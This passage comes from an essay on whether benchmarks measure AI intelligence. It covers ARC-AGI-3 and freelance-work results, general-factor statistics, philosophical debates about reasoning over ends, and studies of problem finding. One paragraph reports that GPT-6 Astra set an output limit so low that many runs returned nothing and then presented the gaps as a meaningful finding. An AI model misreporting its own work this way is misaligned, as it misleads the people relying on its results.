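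The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with better supporting software than the earlier agents had. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

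This is good evidence for those who trust benchmarks. Models had been improving for years on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and then improved rapidly at freelance commissions that were nothing like those tests. In at least this case, the index also matched the freelance results, since the two models that scored about 21% had shared first place on Epoch's index in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

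Epoch's researchers also tested six leading models on 11 tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. They marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. An employee who handed in such work would have had to redo it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 was shown many of Epoch's charts and asked to make another in the same style, it crammed far too much into the new chart.

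In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. The calculation may have been correct, but the number didn't measure the models' abilities. A hospital adviser would make the same kind of error by reading a fall in complaints as an improvement in care when the complaints office had closed.

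Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. The group has since partly automated that step.

The November results fit the index less well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both leading models. The two were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Neither met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

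### Games that do not state their goal

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize organisation, tests something closer to choosing a standard. It succeeds Chollet's grid puzzles and consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must press buttons, watch what changes, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that the games test. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public with no special experience of puzzles, and recorded how many actions they needed on each level.

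GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the games, scoring 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compressed its record of long games. With more basic software, which let the model keep only the notes it chose to write down, the best score was 62.7%. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

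The speed of the change was remarkable. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026, GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also passed 97% by then. The same list shows how little the earlier puzzles revealed about who would do well at the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
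| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the first two tests, in which examples show the rule. On the games, Sonnet 5.5 scores 28 times as high. Part of this gap may come from the supporting software, which changed Astra's score by 37 points. Even so, someone who had seen only the first two columns would have had no reason to expect the gap.

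The term "goal-setting" overstates what the games require. Each game's designer chose its goal, and the player has to discover it. This is like working out someone's unstated aim, and by late 2026 the best models could do it about as well as people, at least in a small world with fixed rules. A player who chose a different goal because it would make a more interesting game would lose points. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

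### What a tie can hide

It might seem that Hong's 17-point difference between two nearly equal models contradicts the idea of a general factor. It doesn't, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose a factor accounts for 75% of the variation on some test, and that models' scores on the test have a standard deviation of 20 points. The other 25% of the variation belongs to the remainders. Two models with exactly the same general factor would still have different remainders, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 20 × √(2 × 0.25), or about 14 points. If the factor accounts for half the variation, as in Epoch's analysis, the figure is 20 points. A gap of 17 between tied models is then quite ordinary. (With only 11 or so tasks, some of it could also be luck.)

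So the same factor can separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one very well but be little help in choosing among this month's leading models for a particular job. People who disagree about whether benchmarks predict real work are often making different comparisons. An economist can learn a lot from a rising index about whether AI will do more office work in two years, but someone choosing between the top two models on that index would do better to try both on the job.

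A total score also hides how a model's abilities differ across subjects. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that it set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. A different set of tasks can also put a different model first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expected AI to have the most impact, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out government and real estate.

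Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that choosing the weights carefully won't solve this problem. They accept roughly Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but deny that anyone can reduce intelligence to one number without making arbitrary choices, because every scoring scheme has an alternative that is about equally plausible and gives a very different result. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman insight and silly mistakes sometimes occurring in the same field. If they are right, a brilliant result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee broad ability, and a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

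The strong correlations across models are some evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel. If abilities varied independently, different weightings would produce very different rankings, but across several years of models they mostly produce similar ones. Their argument is stronger for the models at the top of the index, where changing the weights is enough to change which model ranks first.

### How a system passes a test

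Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof, but it was watching its questioners, who relaxed slightly when it reached the right number. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) cites the horse as a cautionary tale in its introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues that researchers do not yet have adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She would like them to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, neither of which can explain how they reached an answer.

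Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that passing a test doesn't logically imply general intelligence. A system with general intelligence will pass, but so may a system using a method that works only for that test. Roitblat's example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, where the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. Or it could use the fact that each domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Both methods give the correct answer, but only the second also settles the question for a much larger board.

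Testers can get some evidence of whether a system has a general method by also giving it unfamiliar tests. The more of these it passes, the less likely it is to be relying on a separate trick for each. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index both use tasks that are hard to prepare for in detail. Passing such tests can't prove that a system has a general method, but scientists rarely have such proof about people either.

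Roitblat's second complaint is that people do most of the work before the machine starts. They select the problem, put it into a form in which progress is measurable, supply the data and decide what counts as success. The model only adjusts its internal numbers. Roitblat inferred that such models could not solve problems requiring insight unless someone had already published the answer. The AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics that Quanta Magazine mentions count against that forecast. But the standard for success in proving a conjecture is already fixed, because a proof either establishes the conjecture or doesn't. Success at proving conjectures therefore does little to answer the complaint about who selects and frames the problems.

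### Generality instead of intelligence

Some researchers propose to keep the broad testing and give up the claim about a hidden ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that people who use benchmarks to measure intelligence make three separate assumptions. They want systems that can do many things, they believe that a fixed set of tasks can represent those things, and they suppose that a real property called intelligence explains the results. Dhar and colleagues think that only the first is necessary. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks:

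generality of M = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each task comes up. The definition does not refer to what goes on inside the model. Dhar and colleagues also point out that models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles, which many people treat as tests of intelligence, are not always the ones users prefer or the ones that do best on practical tasks.

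They add a second measure because an average may not show whether a model fails on hard tasks or trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty and measure how widely the successes are spread, with a smaller spread counting as greater generality. This rewards a model that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and nothing harder, which is a reasonable definition of being predictable. But the formula can score a weaker model higher. A model that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would get about 3.5, while one that solved every task up to difficulty 10 would get about 0.11. The spread is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

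The proposal would make reports of AI progress more accurate. Anyone can check the claim that a model succeeds at 41% of a given set of freelance projects, whereas the claim that it is more intelligent invites a dispute about what "intelligent" means. The proposal also answers Roitblat's logical point, since it draws no conclusion about methods. But someone still has to specify Q, just as Legg and Hutter's formula needed a reference machine, and f(M, t) makes sense only if each task already has a way of scoring it. A theory of generality in this sense explains even less about choosing standards than a theory of intelligence does, because it gives no reason to expect success to extend beyond the tasks in Q.

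### The missing column

The main objection to relying on benchmark scores is that all the studies of a general factor use tests for which someone else had already decided what a good answer was. The calculation can give a loading only for the tests included, not for an ability that none of them measures. A sports scientist might find that runners who are fast over 100 metres are also fast over 200 and 400, and extract a general factor of speed from the results. The factor would be real and useful, but the results alone couldn't show whether fast runners are good at deciding which races to enter or whether to take up another sport.

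Defenders can accept that an untested ability might be separate from the tested ones, and reply that this is true of every ability before anyone tests it. People once thought that competence at freelance design, or at games with hidden goals, might be separate from competence at exams. When researchers added benchmarks for these abilities, the newer and generally stronger models did better on them too, so it would be surprising if the next ability were an exception. This reply relies only on the observation that abilities have gone together so far, not on a theory of why they do.

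This is a serious argument, and ARC-AGI-3 has made it stronger. Its weakness is that none of the benchmarks added so far leaves the system to decide what the standard should be, although they all state the standard less openly. Freelance projects can be compared with a professional's version, Epoch's tasks have a list of requirements, and the games have a designer who knows how to win. Developers can also train a model on any task where success can be clearly judged. If Epoch's contingent explanation is correct, that may be why these abilities improved at all, and an ability that can't be clearly judged might not improve with them.

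To distinguish between the explanations, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. A test of choosing standards would be a natural candidate, and the closest existing tests are those of research taste. If high-scoring models also chose better problems, without special training in choosing them, that would support the defenders' reply much more strongly than another exam could.

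## The view that intelligence includes judging which ends are worth pursuing

Every benchmark described so far depends on someone who already knows what a good result looks like. Some philosophers think better tests would not solve this problem, because the tests rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In their view, a being that could reach any goal but never ask whether the goal was worth reaching would lack part of intelligence.

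Sasha Mudd argued for this view in late 2026, first in the Aeon essay and then in a paper for the Canadian Journal of Philosophy. According to *The Output Standard* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the paper's argument starts with a harmless practice. Engineers need to know which version of a machine is better, so they judge each by how well it achieves a goal. People then conclude that achieving goals is all there is to intelligence. Finally, institutions start to judge human activities the same way, as though the only point of writing an essay were to have an essay. Mudd calls this outlook "technocentrism".

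Suppose a hospital committee meets every month to argue about priorities, and the managers value the meetings only for the resulting list. An AI system can write an equally good list in a minute, so the managers cancel the meetings as a waste. The lists still look fine, but the members lose whatever they gained by defending their priorities to one another, and nobody was measuring that. Mudd's paper describes a similar sequence in schools and workplaces.

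The Aeon essay traces this outlook to Hume and contrasts it with Kant's. It warns that whoever controls the objective function ends up choosing the ends without anyone noticing. Neely quotes Mudd's statement that "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture".

This may happen often, but a definition of intelligence doesn't make it happen. English officials chose the four-hour target in public, critics attacked it, and officials later revised it, all without a theory of intelligence. Nor does accepting the definition stop anyone from asking who sets the goals. Russell uses it, yet argued in 2019 that machines should pursue people's objectives instead of fixed objectives of their own. (That remedy still takes people's objectives largely as it finds them. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to the whole approach of maximising the fulfilment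 of preferences.)

SmarterArticles cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 70 senior executives, 43% of whom reported fewer constructive debates inside their organisations. This doesn't establish that AI makes organisations stop discussing their aims, because the study reports executives' impressions and the debates may not have been about aims. Mudd's philosophical claim depends on whether reason can assess ends at all, not on evidence of this kind.

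### What Hume and Kant disagreed about

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reasoning does two things, neither of which moves anyone to act. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up an account to learn what sum will pay a debt, but the total wouldn't interest someone who didn't care about paying.

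Hume then argues that if reason cannot create an impulse, it cannot resist one either, because only a contrary impulse can do that. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" include desires and emotions of every kind. He adds that passions such as thirst and anger cannot conflict with the truth as a false belief does, because they do not represent anything.

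Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't work. In both cases the fault lies in the belief. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) gives the example of jumping out of an aeroplane without a parachute, which would be irrational for someone who wrongly believed they could fly, but not for someone who wanted more than anything to find out whether they could.

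On this view, managers in a hospital can still use reason to correct proxies, and any aim they hold for the sake of another. Managers who want shorter waits only because they believe long waits kill patients will lose interest if the records show otherwise, just as Hume's longing for a fruit ends when someone convinces him that it tastes bad. But reason cannot make managers care about patients if they don't already.

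Kant partly agreed that reason serves ends that come from elsewhere. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's for killing him are equally good for achieving their purposes. But he thought people can also use reason to judge whether an aim is permissible. One of his tests is to state the principle behind an action and ask whether one could will that everybody act on it. Suppose someone who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay, knowing they can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the plan would no longer work. Kant held that this reasoning rules the plan out however badly the person wants the money, and that recognising this can by itself move the person to refuse. Hume denied that reasoning alone could move a person in this way.

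The test is better at rejecting aims than at selecting them. It might rule out deceiving patients to raise the hospital's satisfaction scores, but it wouldn't settle whether the standard should be waiting times or deaths. Kant did think that everyone ought to make other people's happiness one of their ends, but he left them a lot of freedom in how to do it. So even if Kant was right about reason, most of the managers' choice would remain open.

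### Practical wisdom and judgment

Aristotle thought that choosing well depends less on principles than on experience. In *Reason v. Rule*, Ganz (2026) explains the distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics* between *techne*, a set of procedures for producing things, and *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is knowing the right thing to do in a particular situation. Aristotle thought that young people could be good at mathematics but not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires familiarity with many particular cases. He also distinguished it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good goal.

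Ganz argues that AI is technique made into a thing, so it cannot deliberate about human goods. The models in Epoch's tests were a little like Aristotle's young mathematician, in that they did better at programming than at work that called for judgement. But Ganz equates technique with fixed rules, and nobody gives a language model a rule for writing a good paragraph. It learns from an enormous number of examples, which is closer to Aristotle's picture of experience than to following a manual. The examples don't include the experience of making a decision and living with it, such as going back to the ward a month later to see who is still there. Researchers would have to test how far reading about other people's decisions can replace that experience.

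The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a different distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to the University of Toronto's summary of the book, AI is capable of "reckoning", or calculation, but human intelligence at its best involves "judgment", which is dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) explains what Smith thinks judgment requires. A system with judgment must distinguish things in the world from its representations of them, and the actual from the merely possible. It must also care about the difference, which means something must matter to it.

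A hospital's records might show waits falling because a clerk has started entering arrival times late. A system that only reckons would report an improvement, though it might detect the error if someone had asked it to check for odd entries. In Smith's view, a system with judgment would treat the records as about people in a waiting room and would want to know what had happened to them. Smith doesn't think that only humans could have such judgment. Schrier (2021), in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, reports that Smith objects to current approaches and not to artificial minds as such.

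Pamuk grants that this ideal may suit a definition of intelligence, but observes that people often fall short of it, as Smith admits. If so, the ideal cannot show that people should always make the decisions that seem to call for judgment. Showing that would require knowing how often people judge well, how often machines go wrong, and how bad the mistakes are. Pamuk adds that Smith gives no way of telling which tasks need judgment. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, might regard even moral choice as a very hard calculation.

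Definitions of intelligence have also changed as machines improved. Pamuk recalls that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people regarded great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but began to dismiss calculation as mindless after machines took it over. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when someone adds a requirement just after a machine has met the old one. But it doesn't count against Aristotle, who separated cleverness from wisdom more than two thousand years before anyone built a computer.

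Many people would fail Smith's test, but that isn't decisive either, since violin playing is a skill with better and worse performances even though most people can't do it. These failures matter more to claims that a machine is less than human because it lacks judgment. For example, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) argues that a faster problem-solver without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence doesn't deserve the name "superhuman". Most people have empathy, but having it doesn't guarantee using it well when choosing a hospital's priorities.

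### How Hume's defenders can reply

Downes gives no reason for rejecting Mudd's conclusion, but points out that the essay leaves out Hume's moral sense. This omission makes Hume seem to leave ends unexamined. In *Sources of Morals*, in an appendix to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that people who were wholly indifferent to an end would also be indifferent to the means. He concludes that something other than reason must make them prefer useful actions to harmful ones, and identifies it as a feeling for the happiness of mankind. In his view, people use reason to work out where an action leads, and approve or disapprove of it through this feeling.

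Someone who shares Hume's view can therefore say that a hospital run for its managers' bonuses has a terrible aim, but that the managers' failing is in their character rather than their intelligence. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) quotes Hume's account of personal merit as mental qualities useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others, and indifference to dying patients is neither. Ordinary language seems to support this division, since "an intelligent criminal" isn't a contradiction, although "a wise criminal" sounds odd. The division also makes it easy to describe a machine that plans brilliantly in pursuit of something worthless, which is possible according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

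Hume also explains why choosing ends feels like reasoning. Some passions, such as benevolence and the general desire for good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. Managers who care about patients they will never meet, and so resist a strong temptation to manipulate the figures, may feel that reason has overcome desire. Hume would say that a calm desire has overcome a violent one, which is what people call strength of mind.

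In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper thinks such explanations are incomplete. Someone might adopt howling at the moon every evening as a final end and pursue it efficiently. Under theories that equate rationality with getting what one wants, this person is rational, though the end seems patently irrational. Piper concludes that either these theories are wrong, or rationality matters less to how people understand themselves than many philosophers suppose.

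Howling at the moon does little or no harm to others, so the problem with it isn't a moral one. But the intuition is less secure than Piper suggests. Gershman's pub visitor also had a strange final end, and many people would sooner call him eccentric, or even admirable, than irrational. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a harder case for Hume. His indifference makes his own life much worse, and it's difficult to say what is wrong with him without saying that he has no reason to treat Tuesdays differently.

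Part of this dispute is about words. In an interview by Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane argues that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments people should be having. In this dispute, the hidden argument is about whether reasoning can improve final ends. If it can, better reasoners should tend to have better ends. Otherwise, developers who want a machine with good ends will have to supply them separately, however well it reasons.

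### Making vague ends specific

In most disagreements about ends in a hospital, the managers already want to provide good care, but "good care" is too vague to act on. The philosophers David Wiggins and Henry Richardson hold that much of our reasoning about ends consists in making such vague ends specific.

Wiggins developed the idea in the 1970s from a puzzle about Aristotle, who sounds like Hume when he writes that people deliberate only about what contributes to their ends. Wiggins replied that something can contribute to an end by being part of it. Moving a nurse to the front desk is a means to good care, whereas relieving a patient's pain is part of good care. Working out what an end consists of is therefore a way of reasoning about the end itself.

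Richardson later explained more exactly what makes one end a specification of another. Roughly, the new end must add detail about what, when, how or for whom, and anything that achieves it must also achieve the original. The second condition separates a specification from a proxy. A department can send every patient home or to a ward within four hours and still treat them badly, so the four-hour target is a proxy for good care. "Good care that reaches the patients in most danger first" is a specification of good care, because nobody could provide the first without providing the second.

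An adviser might first suggest that the managers aim to deliver good care as quickly as possible on average. They picture a busy night with six sprained ankles and one chest pain, and realise they would not want the ankles treated first even if that improved the average. So they decide to treat the patients in most danger first and give everyone else prompt pain relief. A nurse then points out that confused elderly patients rarely ask for pain relief, and the managers add that staff should check whether they need it. The managers can refine their aim this way without deciding how many minutes of waiting are worth one life. They test each version against particular cases and their other commitments, and sometimes revise those commitments too.

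The managers may have had no view about quiet elderly patients before the nurse mentioned them. If so, there was no unstated aim for the adviser to discover, and the managers had to form a view, which they could do well or badly.

Hume's defenders can accept nearly all of this. They can say that the managers' concern for patients supplied the motivation throughout, and that when two specifications fit equally well, feeling decides between them. But they would then have to accept that a large part of choosing a standard is a matter of intelligence. A more intelligent adviser should be better at imagining the busy night, noticing the conflict and remembering the people who don't complain.

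The method is weakest when the vague end is itself bad. A board that cared only about the hospital's reputation could make that aim specific just as skillfully, and its conclusions might fit together perfectly. Richardson would want the board to test the aim against everything else it valued. But if nothing else it valued conflicted with the aim, making the aim more specific would give the board no reason to care about patients.

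### A machine trained to argue about ends

Suppose a developer asks doctors, patients and philosophers to rate arguments about what hospitals should aim for, and rewards a model for arguments they rate highly. Eventually the model argues better than most managers. The ratings are a standard that somebody chose, which raises the separate question of whether choosing a standard is just optimising a higher one. People who hold the different views of reason would also disagree about what the model has learned.

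Hume would not treat the model's training as an objection. Nobody chooses their first desires, and Hume describes benevolence and the love of life as instincts "originally implanted in our natures". The model's arguments might show that it understands consequences and what moves people very well, but they would not show what it was disposed to pursue. Hume says that calm passions are better known by their effects than by how they feel, so an observer should look at how the model acts, especially when acting means giving up something else it was trained to seek.

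A follower of Kant would ask whether the model could reject an end because it found good reason to. Wright (2023) notes in *Humanity Compatible* that even "autonomous" AI agents learn from objectives and rewards that their designers program. Kant meant something stronger by autonomy, the capacity of reason to give itself its own law. If the model argues for patient safety only because raters liked such arguments, its conclusion depends on the raters' preferences, which Kant would have thought incompatible with autonomy.

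Being trained does not by itself rule out autonomy. SmarterArticles quotes Kant's remark, from his lectures, that a human being "is nothing except what education makes out of him". Mudd draws on the same lectures to argue that people make rational capacities their own by exercising them, answering for their reasons under criticism, and forming a settled character. A model in training also gets practice and correction, so the important difference may lie in what the corrections teach. A student who learns to argue for a teacher's favourite conclusions has learned less about ends than one who can show that the teacher is wrong. In an earlier conference abstract, *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, Mudd calls human intelligence "inherently spontaneous" and fundamentally different from artificial intelligence, which suggests that she would expect practice alone to be insufficient.

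Other writers influenced by Kant set a lower requirement or a different one. University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes a paper by Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, who thinks that language models can form principles of action that take account of morally relevant facts, although this doesn't make them moral agents. That might be enough for a hospital that wanted good advice but made the decisions itself. Egginton (2023), in *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, holds that a machine could make real decisions only if it physically sensed the world as well as representing it in code, and experienced the difference. A model could argue very well and still fail this test, as it could fail Smith's requirement that something matter to it. But testing for experience or caring would do little to help the hospital decide whether the advice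 is good.

Wiggins and Richardson's account is the most favourable to the machine. If the machine can start with the vague end "good care", raise the case of the elderly patient whom nobody has mentioned, and propose a more specific end that fits the managers' other commitments, it has done the reasoning, however it was trained. It should also be able to do this for a prison or a school, where the arguments it learned about hospitals won't simply transfer. But its training creates a danger, because raters may prefer a specification that lets them keep all their present habits to one that shows that two of their commitments conflict. A model trained on their ratings could become very good at making vague ends specific in whatever way its listeners find most comfortable.

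## The view that intelligence includes finding problems and making new goals

Some psychologists and AI researchers think that finding problems and inventing goals is an important part of intelligence, and one that ready-made tasks can't reveal. For example, an artist with a blank sheet of paper and no commission must decide what to draw. Reasoning can make a vague goal more specific, but this artist hardly has even a vague goal to start from. The artist can choose inventively or dully without raising any moral question.

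### Artists who look for a problem

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, work they later described in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They called a problem "presented" if somebody had already supplied the question, a method and a way to recognise a good answer, and "discovered" if the person solving it had to find these.

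*The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the pair's 1971 report of their main experiment. Thirty-one male students entered a studio one at a time, where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, a velvet hat and an antique book. Each student moved some of the objects to a second table, arranged them and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs.

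Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi scored three aspects of what each student did before he began to draw. They counted the objects he touched, measured how rarely other students chose the same objects, and graded how thoroughly he explored them. Only moving the objects earned a grade of 1. Feeling an object's weight or texture earned 2, experimenting with it, for example by looking through the prism or refolding the hat, earned 3, and doing both earned 5. A student received one point for each measure on which he was above the median. They scored the drawing stage in a similar way, checking for instance whether the student rearranged the objects halfway through.

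Five well-known artists and critics, who did not know whose drawings they were looking at, rated the results. The correlations with problem finding were:

| Problem finding | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drawing | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| While drawing | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before they started made drawings that the critics considered more original. Their drawings weren't clearly better made, because the correlation between exploration and craftsmanship was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with 31 students. This is some evidence that finding a problem differs from the skill needed to carry out the work. But the critics didn't agree much with one another, and one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels also warned that handling lots of objects doesn't cause originality.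 They treated the handling as a visible sign of something that artists normally do in their heads.

The 1971 report gives little support to Csikszentmihalyi's later recollection that the experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. The closest measure in the report is the share of the drawing time that passed before the final structure appeared, and its correlation with originality was only 0.08.

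The researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers and sales. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that the problem finders had been far more successful, and that eight of the 11 students who had shown the least problem finding had left art altogether. Sawyer doesn't say how many of the other 16 had left. Freeman (1994) adds in *Appendix* that gregarious people and those who could withstand the pressures of the art world were already doing better than others.

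The results after 18 years were more discouraging. Some of the most promising graduates worked in real estate or remodelled old houses, and one was a plumbing contractor in New Jersey. In the wider study, women had outscored men on the creativity tests and received better ratings from their teachers, but none of the women was exhibiting or known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that studying individuals alone could not explain creative success. For the same reason, a successful career is a poor measure of how well someone finds problems.

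### Surprise as a source of problems

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon doubted that finding problems required a special ability. He and his colleagues had written BACON, a program that looked for mathematical laws in data and rediscovered some famous ones. Csikszentmihalyi objected in 1988 that the programmers had done the creative part by giving BACON data they knew contained a regularity, along with methods for describing regularities. A bright high-school student with the same help could probably have found the laws too, and nobody would have called the student a creative scientist.

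In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) argues that scientists search for problems much as they search for solutions. He gives an example from 1935, when he was a student studying how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities on them. According to economic theory, officials should have compared what the next dollar would achieve in each use. Nobody was doing this, and he couldn't see how anyone could. This surprise led him to a new problem, which he was still working on 52 years later, of how people make decisions when they can't do the calculation that the theory requires.

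Simon thought this involved nothing mysterious. Another of his group's programs, KEKADA, already searched for an explanation when a result violated its expectations, and the group had used it to simulate the research that uncovered how the body makes urea.

This account explains convincingly how one problem leads to another, but it is less helpful about the first problem, which Simon admits came from his professor. Csikszentmihalyi also wanted a creative machine to be able to refuse a problem it did not think worth working on. KEKADA could be surprised only in the course of research that somebody had assigned to it.

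### Children who take the long way round

Young children regularly turn an easy task into a harder one. Most did so when the psychologists Chu and Schulz (2023) made a game of getting a pencil from the wall. In a companion experiment, which Gershman also describes, they put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral made of tape and coloured dots. Every child walked straight to the box when told to fetch the stickers, but most followed the spiral when told to play.

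The players' behavior made sense, because once a child has decided that the game is to follow the spiral, walking along it is efficient. Psychologists call this "conditional rationality", meaning efficient pursuit of a goal that may be arbitrary. Even two-year-olds show it. In an older study, an adult pretended to squirt toothpaste on one of two toy pigs, and the children cleaned the correct pig.

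Gershman suggests that children choose the harder route because its result is less predictable, so they learn more about what they can do. A child who jumps for a pencil learns how high they can jump. That is plausible, but the children may have enjoyed jumping, or guessed that an adult who talks about playing doesn't want the obvious solution. The adult had also suggested a game to get the pencil, so the children chose how to get it more than the goal itself.

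### An agent that chooses its own goal

Gershman has tried to turn this kind of explanation into mathematics. The agent in the model alternates between two jobs. It picks a goal, which determines what will earn a reward, and then it works out how to reach that goal. In each situation it has an estimate of the reward still to come, and it corrects the estimate when things go better or worse than expected. The correction depends on the prediction error:

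δ = R + γ × V̂(next situation) − V̂(present situation)

R is the reward in the present situation, V̂ is the agent's estimate, and γ is the discount for each step of delay, here 0.9. A positive error means that things went better than the agent expected.

Suppose a goal is three steps away and brings a single reward of 1, after which the attempt ends. An agent that underrates its chances might have these estimates and errors on the way:

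| Situation | Estimate | Prediction error | Discount | Discounted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.070 |
| One step on | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Two steps on | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.032 |
| Goal | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.729 | 0.292 |

The discounted errors add up to 0.529, which is the goal's expected prediction error. There is a much quicker way to get this number. The goal's true value at the start is its discounted reward, 0.729, and subtracting the agent's first estimate of 0.20 leaves 0.529. The two methods always agree, because every estimate after the first enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. Only the rewards and the first estimate are left:

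expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

The cancellation requires the agent to hold its estimates fixed, or nearly so, during the calculation. Gershman proposes that the agent should choose the goal for which this difference is largest. The paper has no numerical example of such a choice, but three goals are enough to show how it works:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
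|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Unreachable | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The agent picks the learnable goal, and its estimate rises as it practises. When the estimate is 0.50, the difference is still 0.23, but when it reaches 0.73, the difference is zero. The agent then has no more reason to pursue this goal than the one it had already mastered, so it needs a new goal. An agent that maximised value would keep choosing the mastered goal for ever, because its true value, 0.81, is the highest.

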